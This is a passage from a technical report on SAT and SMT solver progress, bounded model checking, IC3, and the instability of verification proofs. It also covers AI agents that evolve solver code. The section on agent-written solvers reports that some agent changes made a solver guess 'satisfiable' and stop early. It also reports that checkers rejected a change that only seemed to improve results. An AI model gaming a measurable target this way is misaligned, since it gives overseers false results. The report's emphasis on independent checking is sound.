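The same effect inflates some of the results in *GaloisSAT*. Its solver, which uses both graphics processors and ordinary ones, has a PAR-2 score 8.4 times better than Kissat's on satisfiable problems, mostly because it solved all 179 of them and Kissat solved 157. On the 214 unsatisfiable problems, it solved 178 and Kissat solved 167. Its score there is only 1.3 times better because its average still includes 36 timeouts.

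For verification, the number of timeouts may be a better summary of the museum's data, since an engineer has to deal with each one. On the 2022 problems, MiniSat timed out 253 times and Kissat-MAB 116 times. But competition organisers look for hard problems, so this does not mean that timeouts in everyday verification have halved. A better solver has few timeouts to remove on obligations that MiniSat already settled in a second.

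### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The sequential track of the 2025 SAT Competition had 400 problems, 184 of them new. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the winner with 327 solved, followed by two other Kissat variants with 321 and 317. The winner solved more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up (173 to 163) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (154 to 158). For verification, this means the winner was better than the runner-up at finding counterexamples and slightly worse at completing proofs.

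The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 problems with the same time limit, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by SAtRes, a solver research group in Karlsruhe. The organisers choose a new set of problems each year, so the lower number does not mean that solvers have got worse. The best parallel solver solved 300 problems and the best cloud solver solved 301, both with much less time per problem.

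Satsuma breaks symmetries, such as the one between interchangeable pigeonholes, before Kissat starts. Symmetry-breaking tools usually add long constraints that keep only the first of several equivalent assignments in dictionary order, and these can make the formula much larger. In the SAT 2026 proceedings (edited by Ignatiev and Szeider, 2026), Anders, Codel and Heule describe a version of Satsuma that instead adds only clauses of one or two literals, which simplify the formula. The simpler formula may have new symmetries, so the tool can repeat the process.

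As a preprocessing step for CaDiCaL, this method improved PAR-2 by 22% on the 2025 problems but by only 12% on the broader anniversary set. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists a version of Kissat with an older symmetry-breaking tool one problem behind the leader in the prize category for satisfiable formulas. Puzzles and scheduling problems tend to have many interchangeable parts. Ordinary program code probably has fewer, though a chip with many identical cores or memory banks may benefit from symmetry breaking.

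Parity reasoning is another way to go beyond plain resolution. Beame and Sun (in Ignatiev and Szeider, eds.) present a CDCL variant that learns whether sums of variables are odd or even. They tested it on Tseitin formulas, contradictory systems of parity constraints that can require exponentially long resolution proofs, and its running time appears to grow almost polynomially.

### Solvers that AI agents wrote or improved

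The developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, the winning solver of 2025, used large language models to optimise existing solver code, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further with SATLUTION, a system from the chip company NVIDIA in which AI agents revise an entire solver over many cycles.

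SATLUTION started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent proposed a change and another wrote it. The new solver first had to compile and pass 115 small tests. It then had to solve formulas with known answers, and a program checked every satisfying assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability. A cluster of 800 nodes then ran the solver on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition, and the agents received the results. Over 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 9 became much slower. The evaluation pipeline caught all of these failures.

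The three best solvers then solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 problems from 2025, which the agents had never used. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 on the same machines. The process took weeks and cost less than $20,000, mostly for about 90,000 processor hours of testing. Kissat-MAB, the 2021 winner, solved 137 more of the 2022 problems than MiniSat, the 2006 winner, a gain of about nine a year. The lead of 13 on the 2025 problems, a different set, therefore equals very roughly a year and a half of earlier progress.

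People still did important parts of the work. Yu and colleagues built the checking and evaluation programs and wrote the agents' initial rules. The agents struggled when left alone, so in later stages the researchers steered the main ideas themselves. In a trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the agents' changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may need less steering, but independent checking is essential however capable the agents are, because they can cheat to meet a measurable target.

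The choice of target also affected which formulas the solver got better at. While the agents aimed mainly to solve more problems, they improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. After cycle 33 the researchers added PAR-2 to the feedback, and the agents shifted towards satisfiable formulas, where faster solutions improved the score more. Someone evolving a solver for verification could choose a reward that favours proofs.

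Agents have also written new solvers. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes an SMT solver with no human-written code except its underlying SAT engine, CaDiCaL. The solver handles equations involving functions that are assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. It solved 7,468 of the standard problems for this theory, while two mature solvers, Z3 and cvc5, solved 7,500 and 7,494. But it was within a second of the fastest solver on only 6,486 problems.

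The agent went beyond routine programming when it found a way to speed up a family of problems called equational diamonds. In these problems, x₁ equals x₂ through one of two intermediate values, x₂ equals x₃ through one of two others, and so on, yet the formula also says that x₁ differs from the last x. A basic SMT solver has to try every combination of routes, 2ⁿ for n links. Janota and Olšák described the pattern to the agent and asked for a way to avoid this exponential search. It devised a preprocessing step that finds the equalities common to both routes, such as x₁ = x₂, and adds them to the formula. The solver then finished these problems immediately. Janota and Olšák had recognised the difficulty themselves, and researchers already knew other remedies, but the agent found this one from a short prompt.

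The agent was less successful at producing proofs. Lean accepted only 285 of the 4,169 proofs it tried to check. Most of the others failed in Lean's automatic tactics or exceeded a resource limit, and the researchers found no proof of a false result. Early versions of the solver had serious faults, such as ignoring "and" and "or". Automatic testing with random formulas helped the agent find many of the solver's bugs.

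A more recent agent-written solver outperforms human-written ones, at least on one theory. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presents primo, an SMT solver for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. It solves more problems than OpenSMT, which won this category of the 2026 SMT competition, and has a better PAR-2 score. The agent made about a thousand commits in a month and needed considerable human supervision, because its first implementations were usually correct in outline but slow. Primo's developers cannot rule out that the underlying model was trained on existing solvers. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes a related attempt to build a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, from research papers instead of an existing codebase.

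### Real progress or a better fit to the benchmarks?

SATLUTION passed a reasonable test for overfitting, since its agents saw only the 2024 problems and its solvers still led on the 2025 problems. However, the 2025 problems came from the same competition, and more than half were older submissions. The researchers also reported the three best of many versions, which overstates the result if they picked them by their 2025 scores. The human-written solver SBVA-CaDiCaL led by 53 problems on one year's set and trailed on another, so SATLUTION's 13-problem lead on a single set is weak evidence of a general improvement.

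AutoSAT uses language models to rewrite a few heuristics of a simple CDCL solver. When Sun and colleagues tested it on 19 datasets, it beat MiniSat and its tuned variants on 12, but Kissat and its variants on only 4. Improving a simple solver is evidently much easier than improving one that experts have refined for years.

Most of SATLUTION's changes adjust or combine known techniques. For example, the solver learns during a run how much effort to spend on shortening clauses, and it stores its watch lists more compactly. Yu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any single change because the new code was too entangled. Such fast tuning is useful, but the larger gains in the museum's record mostly came from new kinds of simplification and search. AI agents could also speed up advances of that kind by implementing published ideas that no developer has had time to build into a fast solver;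 the equational diamonds are a small example.

Progress may also become harder to follow in the official results, because the 2026 SAT Competition puts AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into separate subcategories that aren't eligible for the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. AI-improved solvers also still depend on a small set of human-written ones. At least four of the five codebases behind SATLUTION are Kissat or variants of it. University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that the competition gave Kissat's main developer, Armin Biere, a special award in 2026 for open-source solvers that many winners had built on.

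A solver that fits one kind of formula unusually well may be exactly what a verification team needs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* argues for generating a fresh solver for each workload. A company with a million similar proof obligations a month could let agents improve a solver on last month's obligations and test it on this month's. It would not matter if the solver did worse than Kissat on pigeonhole formulas, as long as a separate program checked every answer. But the solver could lose its advantage as AI agents changed the code being verified, and the company would then have to repeat the process.

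## Bounded model checking and how its cost grows with depth

A SAT formula has a fixed number of variables, but a program can loop for hours and a chip runs for billions of clock cycles. Bounded model checking (BMC) therefore considers only the first k steps. The tool chains together k copies of the formula that describes one step, then uses a SAT solver to look for a path to a forbidden state. The faster the computation needed grows with k, the less additional behaviour extra computing power can cover.

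### One formula for k steps

Let I(s) be true if s is a possible initial state, T(s, s′) if the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and Bad(s) if s violates the specification. In a circuit, a state is the contents of all registers and a step is one clock cycle. The formula for bound k is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, including the inputs that cause it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input sequence leads from an initial state to a bad state within k steps. For a circuit with 32 input bits and k = 100, that covers 2³²⁰⁰ input sequences, far more than any test suite could. But the result doesn't cover step 101 or anything after it, and a chip running at 1 GHz reaches that step in about 100 nanoseconds.

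For software, k usually limits the number of loop iterations. The C Bounded Model Checker (CBMC) works directly on C code such as this:

```
int buf[4];
void clear(unsigned n) {
  unsigned i = 0;
  while (i < n) { buf[i] = 0; i++; }
}
```

With a bound of 3, CBMC replaces the loop with three nested copies of its body, roughly as follows:

```
i0 = 0;
if (i0 < n) {
  assert(i0 < 4);  buf[i0] = 0;  i1 = i0 + 1;
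  if (i1 < n) {
    assert(i1 < 4);  buf[i1] = 0;  i2 = i1 + 1;
    if (i2 < n) {
      assert(i2 < 4);  buf[i2] = 0;  i3 = i2 + 1;
      assert(!(i3 < n));     // unwinding assertion
    }
  }
}
```

Each assignment creates a new variable, so the code becomes a set of equations. CBMC then bit-blasts them, translating the arithmetic on machine words into a SAT formula over single bits.

The three array accesses use positions 0, 1 and 2, all valid. The unwinding assertion at the end fails because the loop would continue if n were 4 or more. With a bound of 5, CBMC finds the actual bug. If n is 5, the fifth iteration writes to `buf[4]`, just past the end of the array.

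If every caller guarantees that n is at most 4, a bound of 4 gives a complete proof. All array accesses are valid and the unwinding assertion holds, so no execution continues beyond the unrolled code. But an engineer can switch off the unwinding assertion or replace it with an assumption that the loop has ended. A clean result then covers only executions with at most k iterations of each loop, and the original function would pass at a bound of 3 despite its bug.

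### What each extra unrolling costs

Frânculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured the cost for six small programs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Three of them gave these results:

| Bound k | Bubble sort | Binary search | In-place merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 s, 0.13 million clauses | 0.06 s, 0.07 million | 3.95 s, 1.3 million |
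| 20 | 0.84 s, 0.64 million | 0.09 s, 0.12 million | 41.9 s, 5.4 million |
| 50 | 6.47 s, 4.5 million | 0.24 s, 0.29 million | 3,082 s, 36.6 million |
| 100 | 32.58 s, 19.7 million | 0.51 s, 0.59 million | timed out |

Bubble sort has one loop inside another, so unrolling both k times produces k² copies of the inner body. Doubling k from 50 to 100 multiplied the number of clauses by 4.3, memory by four (from 845 to 3,393 MB) and time by five.

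A factor of 5.04 per doubling means that time grows as k^2.33, so 1,000 times more computing could raise the bound by a factor of 1,000^(1/2.33), or about 19, from 100 to about 1,900. Memory grows as k², so that run would need about 1.3 terabytes. The 16 GB machine would run out of memory at a bound of about 217, after a little over three minutes and only six times the computation of the run at k = 100. Most of the thousandfold increase would therefore be useless without more memory. Even the factor of 19 is probably optimistic, since the exponent rose from 1.9 to 2.3 over the measured range.

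For merge sort, by contrast, the formula grew by a factor of 6.8 between k = 20 and k = 50, about as fast as a quadratic, but solving time grew by a factor of 74. At k = 50, the formula had less than twice as many clauses as the one for bubble sort at k = 100, yet took 95 times as long to solve. Frânculescu attributes this to pointer operations, which force CBMC to track more and more possible memory layouts.

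The thesis describes the growth as exponential, but four measurements are too few to establish that. Between the last two measurements, time doubled on average with every 4.8 added unrollings. If that rate continues, a thousandfold increase in computing would raise the bound from 50 to about 98. If time instead grows as a power of the bound k, fitted to the same two measurements, the bound would reach about 218.

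The other heap program, which converts a singly linked list into a doubly linked one, timed out at k = 50. However, the thesis lists the same numbers of variables and clauses for it as for merge sort at every smaller bound. Two different programs are unlikely to produce formulas of the same size at every bound, so one set of measurements is probably wrong.

The binary search results show that the work of checking depends on how the loops are written rather than on how long the program takes to run. Searching 100 entries takes about seven iterations, but CBMC still creates 100 copies of the loop body if the bound is 100, so the formula grows linearly with the bound. These runs all ended with a failed check, so their times measure the search for a violation, which can be much quicker than completing a proof. Two floating-point programs without loops took the same time at every bound.

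Raising the bound in stages takes little extra time when each run takes several times as long as the one before. For bubble sort, runs at k = 10, 20, 50 and 100 took 40 seconds in total, compared with 33 seconds for the last run alone. Frânculescu recommends this approach, which also finds shallow bugs first.

### Linear, polynomial and exponential circuits

Six textbook programs are weak evidence about circuits. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) unrolled 766 circuits from a hardware verification benchmark to depths of up to 100. They solved each formula from scratch using CaDiCaL with its simplification techniques turned off, then fitted curves to the running times. Time grew linearly with formula size for 333 circuits, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 had too few data points.

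If the trends continued, a thousandfold increase in computing would therefore allow 1,000 times the depth for the 43% of circuits labelled linear, but only a fixed number of additional steps for the 19% labelled exponential. These labels depend on curve fits over a limited range, however, and the procedure slightly favours the linear model. Clause learning is part of the reason so many circuits scale linearly. With a solver that does not learn clauses, the number of linear circuits fell to 169 and the number of exponential ones rose to 236.

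The study also rules out small treewidth and community structure as explanations for why some industrial formulas are easy. An unrolled circuit forms a chain of steps, so its formula has small treewidth, and an algorithm designed for small treewidth would scale linearly on every circuit. CDCL does not, so treewidth cannot explain why only some circuits are easy for it. The variables form clear clusters in both the easy and the hard circuits, so community structure cannot explain the difference either.

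After working through the first few steps, a solver can summarise the relevant facts about them in clauses about the registers at the next step. Zhang and colleagues call a sequence of such summaries a proofdoor if each is strong enough to show that the later steps cannot reach a violation. On many linear circuits, the summaries stayed the same size as the depth grew, and the solver usually derived equivalent information step by step. On most of the exponential circuits tested, the summaries grew exponentially or the solver did not derive them in order.

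This evidence covers only some of the circuits, since the strongest summaries could be computed for just 60 linear and 28 exponential ones. But shuffling the clauses and literals of linear formulas, which changes the solver's choices without making the logical problem harder, increased the average solving time by 738%. One circuit scaled linearly at even depths and exponentially at odd depths.

### Getting past the bound

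If a summary that holds before a step always holds after it, the tool doesn't need to unroll any further. Several methods turn a bounded search into an unbounded proof, and a three-bit counter is enough to compare them. The counter starts at 0, counts up to 5, then returns to 0, and it should never reach 7. Its update rule is `x = (x == 5) ? 0 : x + 1`, with 7 + 1 wrapping round to 0. States 6 and 7 are therefore unreachable, but if the counter were at 6, it would move to 7.

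**Completeness thresholds.** The counter visits all its reachable states within five steps, so if BMC finds no violation at k = 5, the counter never reaches 7. A bound large enough to prove this is called a completeness threshold. One such bound is the reachability diameter, the number of steps in the shortest path to the most distant reachable state.

The diameter can be very large. A 64-bit counter that runs through all its values has a diameter of 2⁶⁴ − 1. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives an upper bound on the threshold that is exponential in the number of state bits. The diameter is also hard to find. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods essentially have to compute all the reachable states, which would already settle the original question.

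A SAT solver can look for a different threshold, the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, but this can be far too large. A 32-bit register that loads a new input every cycle can reach any value in one step, yet it can also go through all 4.3 billion values before repeating one. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) points out that this gap can be exponential and that computing the recurrence diameter is very hard for compactly described systems.

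In software, a passing unwinding assertion shows that the bound is large enough for a loop. This works well for loops with a small fixed limit, but *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*, by Gadelha, Ismail and Cordeiro, gives the example of a loop that adds 2 to a total n times, where n can be any positive 32-bit number. Unrolling it completely would take 2³² − 1 copies of the loop body.

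**k-induction.** Ordinary induction proves that a property holds at the start and that every step from a good state leads to another good state. This fails for the three-bit counter because 6 satisfies the specification but leads to 7, which does not. k-induction strengthens the assumption by requiring k consecutive good states before the final step. For k = 2, a counterexample would need a good state that leads to 6, but no state does. The induction step therefore succeeds, and together with a check of the first two states, it proves that the property always holds.

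Whether a small k is enough depends on the unreachable states. Suppose a 64-bit counter returns to 0 after 999,999,999,999 and should never reach its maximum value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The values from one trillion to 2⁶⁴ − 2 form a chain of unreachable good states that leads to the bad one. Induction fails until k exceeds the length of this chain, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. This is even worse than BMC, which would need about a trillion steps to cover all the reachable states.

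Gadelha and colleagues combine the methods for C programs. Their tool looks for a counterexample within k iterations, checks whether the loops have fully unrolled, and tries an induction step. If all three checks are inconclusive, it increases k. A parallel version runs them as separate processes.

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), searches for inductive invariants without unrolling the system. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad state. Both counters have a simple one, x < 6 for the three-bit counter and x < 10¹² for the large one. The second can be written in at most 64 clauses over the counter's bits, even though the counter has a trillion reachable states.

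As Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IC3-Evolve*, explain, IC3 maintains a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Frame Fᵢ includes every state reachable within i steps, and usually some unreachable ones. On the three-bit counter, it could proceed as follows:

1. F₀ contains only 0, and F₁ contains every state except 7.
2. The solver looks for a state in F₁ that can move to 7, and finds 6.
3. It checks whether F₀ can move to 6. It cannot, so IC3 can remove 6 from F₁.
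4. IC3 generalises this result by ignoring some bits. In binary, 6 is 110. Ignoring the last bit gives the clause "the first two bits are not both 1", which also excludes 7 and means x < 6.
5. The solver checks whether a step from any state with x < 6 gives another such state. It does, so the clause also holds in F₂. The two frames become equal, and x < 6 is the invariant.

Each query contains only one copy of T, however deep the system is. The hard part is instead finding clauses that generalise well. In step 4, IC3 could have ignored the second bit and obtained x < 4, which is true one step after the start but false after four. That clause would not carry forward to every later frame, so IC3 would eventually have to learn a weaker one. Clauses can also be too specific. Excluding unreachable states one at a time could take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ clauses for the large counter. Some designs have no short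 invariant of this form, so IC3 can run out of time even when the property is true.

### What model checkers solve in competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) compares tools that combine these methods. Each tool gets one hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores, and can use up to 120 GB of memory. The bit-level tracks describe circuits as individual gates, while the word-level tracks keep machine words and, in one case, memory arrays. Most tracks are about safety, meaning that a bad state is never reached. The liveness track, which returned in 2025, covers properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". These tools solved the most problems, according to HWMCC (2024) and Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*:

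| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | rIC3, 248 of 319 | rIC3, 274 of 330 |
| Word-level, without arrays | rIC3, 249 of 319 | rIC3, 267 of 330 |
| Word-level, with arrays | AVR, 200 of 321 | Pono, 165 of 310 |
| Bit-level liveness | not held | nuXmv, 220 of 264 |

In 2025, 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level ones were not solved by any tool. Arrays were the hardest category, where the winner solved only 53% of the problems. The organisers had first removed 5,412 problems that every participating tool solved within ten seconds, so these failure rates describe difficult problems, not everyday work. There seems to have been no competition in 2026. The *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, eds., 2026) contain no report on one, although that conference hosted the previous two.

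In the competition, rIC3 runs 11 versions of IC3, four of BMC and one of k-induction in parallel. It also performs well on a single thread. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares single-threaded IC3 engines on 840 problems. rIC3 solved 606, and the runner-up, nuXmv, solved 533.

One reason is a SAT solver built for IC3, which generates huge numbers of queries that usually take only milliseconds each. The solver ignores the parts of the circuit that cannot affect the current query, and it chooses variables using a simpler data structure with less overhead. With MiniSat instead, rIC3 solved only 564 problems. rIC3 also puts more effort into generalisation when a state has proved hard to exclude. With a fixed generalisation strategy, it solved 590.

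Some of rIC3's other techniques help on a few problems but hurt on others. A version that allowed invariants to refer to signals inside the circuit, as well as to registers, solved fewer problems in total (564) but solved 12 that no other tested version could. This is a good reason to run different versions side by side. The tool is weaker on arithmetic because it translates everything into single bits, and it cannot handle arrays.

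The best model checkers have improved more slowly than rIC3's victories might suggest. In 2025, the organisers ran the 2020 version of ABC Superprove, an earlier winner, outside the official ranking. It solved 255 of the bit-level safety problems, only 19 fewer than rIC3, although it did not have to produce the certificates that competitors had to provide for their proofs.

Miao and colleagues had AI agents propose changes to a simple reference implementation of IC3 over 200 rounds, while independent tools checked every proof and counterexample. On 302 industrial problems with a 30-minute limit, the resulting program solved 225, compared with 187 for the reference implementation and 182 for a version of rIC3. That version used CaDiCaL instead of rIC3's own SAT solver, so it lacked one of rIC3's main advantages. The evolved program and this version of rIC3 each found 36 counterexamples, but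 the evolved program produced 189 proofs and rIC3 produced 146. One proposed change appeared to solve nine more problems during development, but the checkers rejected its results.

### Bounded checking in industry

Many companies use BMC without trying to prove anything beyond the bound. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that chip designers commonly rely on deep but incomplete searches, and that several earlier competitions had a separate track for them. A search to depth 500 can find many serious bugs, even though it can't rule out bugs at later steps.

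Amazon's engineers have used CBMC on boot loaders, encryption code and an operating system for small connected devices. They usually check one function at a time to avoid unrolling a whole system. An engineer writes a unit proof, a short program that calls the function with any inputs that meet stated assumptions. The engineer also replaces some of the surrounding code with simple models. This turns one deep proof into many shallow ones that can run in parallel.

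*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) measured the effort of proving memory safety, the absence of errors such as reading past the end of an array. The study covered 73 unit proofs written for four embedded operating systems. On average, each took 87 minutes to write and 61 seconds to run. That adds up to about 106 hours of human work and 74 minutes of computing, so faster solvers would have saved very little of the initial effort. Rerunning the proofs after a change takes little effort unless someone has to revise the assumptions.

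The researchers also put known defects back into the code. The unit proofs detected 74% of them, and larger bounds exposed another 9%. The remaining 17% went undetected even with the larger bounds. More unrolling cannot expose a defect if an assumption excludes the input that triggers it, or if a simple model has replaced the code that contains it. The work also uncovered 19 new defects.

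## SMT solvers in program verification

Bounded model checking unrolls a loop because the tool has no description of what the loop achieves. Program verifiers such as Dafny, F* and Verus (for Rust code) require the programmer to supply one as a loop invariant, a property that holds before every iteration. The verifier can then prove the loop correct for any number of iterations by examining a single one. It writes each proof obligation as a logical formula, called a verification condition, and sends it to an SMT solver, usually Microsoft's Z3.

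### One loop, three queries

In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the example of a function that finds an upper bound for the numbers in a list. In simplified notation:

```
ub = 0
for each position i in a:
    invariant: a[j] ≤ ub whenever 0 ≤ j < i
    if a[i] > ub then ub = a[i]
return ub
ensures: a[j] ≤ ub whenever 0 ≤ j < len(a)
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The programmer, or an AI model, also supplies the invariant. Verus turns the function into three queries. The invariant must hold at the start, which is trivial because no position comes before 0. It must imply the `ensures` line at the end, which it does because i has then reached len(a). And every iteration must preserve it. Verus negates this last obligation, which gives four statements:

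```
1.  0 ≤ i < len(a)
2.  for all j: if 0 ≤ j < i, then a[j] ≤ ub
3.  new = a[i] if a[i] > ub, otherwise new = ub
4.  not (for all j: if 0 ≤ j < i + 1, then a[j] ≤ new)
```

If the four statements contradict one another, no iteration can break the invariant. The actual query is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about vectors and other standard types.

Verifiers of this kind check each function separately. Code that calls a function can rely on its `ensures` line but not on its body, so a programmer can rewrite the body without invalidating the callers' proofs. The verifier therefore does many small proofs instead of one large proof that follows every call, but every function needs a specification.

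### Theory solvers and bit-blasting

Most SMT solvers used in program verification combine a SAT solver with several theory solvers. The SAT solver treats each comparison, such as j < i, as a true/false variable and assigns it a value. The theory solvers check whether all the comparisons can have their assigned values at once. If they cannot, a theory solver returns a clause that rules out the combination, and the SAT solver uses it like any other learned clause.

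In the example, line 4 means that some position breaks the bound. The solver names it j₀, so 0 ≤ j₀ < i + 1 and a[j₀] > new. It also applies line 2 to j₀. The search could then go as follows:

1. The SAT solver guesses that j₀ < i. Line 2 gives a[j₀] ≤ ub, and new is at least ub, so the arithmetic solver reports a conflict.
2. The SAT solver sets j₀ < i to false. The only integer from i up to, but not including, i + 1 is i itself, so the arithmetic solver derives j₀ = i.
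3. The equality solver adds the lemma (j₀ ≠ i ∨ a[j₀] = a[i]), which holds in every program.
4. Since new is at least a[i], it is also at least a[j₀], which contradicts a[j₀] > new. No choices remain, and the query is unsatisfiable.

CBMC uses bit-blasting, which works without theory solvers and reproduces the wrap-around of machine words exactly. The faulty midpoint function from the first section shows why this matters, because with unbounded integers (lo + hi)/2 always lies between lo and hi, and the bug disappears. Verus reasons about unbounded integers, but it catches the bug by also requiring a proof that each result fits its machine type.

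Bit-blasting turns a 32-bit addition into a chain of 32 one-bit adders with at most 14 clauses each, or about 450 clauses in total. A 64-bit multiplication needs about 2,000 such adders and 34,000 clauses. CDCL can handle formulas of that size, but multiplier circuits are notoriously hard for it. Proving x × y = y × x by bit-blasting becomes impractical well below 32 bits, although an SMT solver can prove it instantly by sorting the factors before bit-blasting. Because bit-blasting produces an ordinary SAT formula, a distributed SAT solver can do the search, as Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) showed with the SMT solver Bitwuzla.

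### What is decidable, and at what cost

A theory is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every formula in it. Without any "or", equality takes roughly n log n steps, and linear arithmetic over the real numbers takes polynomial time. (Linear means that the formula multiplies variables only by constants.) Alternatives and quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists", raise the cost steeply:

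| What the formula contains | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Equality, arrays and linear arithmetic, no quantifiers | NP-complete, like SAT |
| Machine words, no quantifiers | NP-complete in the number of bits |
| Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | Decidable, at least doubly exponential |
| Polynomials over the real numbers with quantifiers | Decidable, doubly exponential |
| Polynomials over the integers | Undecidable |
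| Unspecified functions with quantifiers | Undecidable |

With doubly exponential growth, extra hardware barely helps in the worst case. If a problem took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, going from n = 10 to n = 11 would multiply the number of steps by 2¹⁰²⁴.

Verification conditions usually mix quantifiers, functions and integers. No algorithm can confirm every valid statement of this kind, however long it runs. Solvers therefore use methods that often succeed on the formulas verifiers produce but sometimes fail to prove valid ones.

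### Triggers

The difficulty with "for all" statements is choosing which values to try. Line 2 of the example covers infinitely many integers j, but the proof needs only j₀. Verifiers guide the choice with triggers, which are patterns that determine when the solver applies a quantified statement. The trigger for line 2 is a[j], so the solver applies the line to any t for which a[t] occurs in the query. Here it applies the line to j₀, which completes the proof, and to i, which adds nothing. If the trigger had used a different list, nothing would have matched and the solver would have returned "unknown".

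A trigger can also match too often. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give this small case:

```
for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x)        trigger: f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches the trigger, which produces f(1) > f(0). The new term f(1) also matches, and after three rounds the solver has f(3) > 0 and a contradiction. Without the last line, there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever. A programmer whose obligation is false may therefore get a timeout instead of a counterexample.

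Solvers guard against such loops by limiting the depth of these chains. A limit may not be enough if each application creates two terms that match again, because the number of applications then roughly doubles with every level. A limit of 30 levels allows about half a billion applications.

For queries of this kind, managing quantifiers seems to matter more than SAT speed. Sundance, a new SMT solver with interchangeable parts, has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3. When Shah and colleagues replaced its modern SAT engine, CaDiCaL, with MiniSat, the share of Verus queries it solved fell only from 87.4% to 83.5%. By contrast, a modern solver solved nearly twice as many of the SAT competition problems described earlier as MiniSat did. During Sundance's development, a small change in how it stores constants increased the number of solved queries by 9.9%. Two decades of progress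 in SAT solving have therefore probably helped program verifiers less than the competition results suggest.

### Proofs that fail after a harmless change

With a depth limit, whether the solver finishes a proof can depend on the order in which it applies the rules, which can depend on the order of the lines in the file. Suppose the query above also contains the rule f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x). The depth limit is 3, and the verifier counts each use of the new rule as three levels because it takes a lot of computation. The solver can reach f(2) at depth 2 by applying the first rule twice, or at depth 3 by applying the new rule once. It then needs one more level to derive f(3) > f(2). If it reached f(2) at depth 2, it finishes the proof. If it used the new rule first, it may stop and return "unknown".

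In *Mariposa* (2023), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues measured how common such instability is. They took 17,043 queries from six verification projects that used Dafny, F* and the Serval framework. For each query, they generated up to 60 variants with each of three kinds of change: shuffling the statements, renaming variables and functions, and changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects whether the query is true. They counted a query as stable if at least 95% of its variants succeeded within 60 seconds, as unsolvable if fewer than 5% did, and as unstable if the share fell in between or the three kinds of change gave different results.

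With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds left the unstable share almost unchanged. Solver upgrades often increased instability. Between a 2019 version of Z3 and one from 2020, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and the researchers traced 192 of them to two small code changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". The rate during development is probably higher, because the queries came from finished projects whose developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs.

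Later measurements vary widely with the tool and the difficulty of the query. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reran the test on projects written in Verus. All 363 queries from one project were stable, and only 5 of 1,472 from another were unstable. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 variants of queries from other sources, including bounded model checking. With Z3, 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries were unstable, compared with 29% of those chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. Solving times also varied more, relative to their average, for slow queries, so instability is worst where proofs are already slow.

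### Remedies, and code that never stops changing

Much of the instability seems fixable. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of it to irrelevant facts in the query, such as the thousands of lines of general background that a verifier adds. They built a filter to remove these facts. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) puts each query into a standard form, so that renamed or reordered versions look alike to the solver. Zhou, Shah and colleagues, in *Cazamariposas*, diagnose and repair proofs after they fail.

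Cebeci and colleagues corrected the way Z3 counts depth, so that the outcome no longer depends on which path the solver takes first. The fix is part of Z3 5.0. They tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 queries from the Mariposa study. All 55 queries had been unstable both in the Z3 version each query's project was built with and in the newest version. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the variants still failed.

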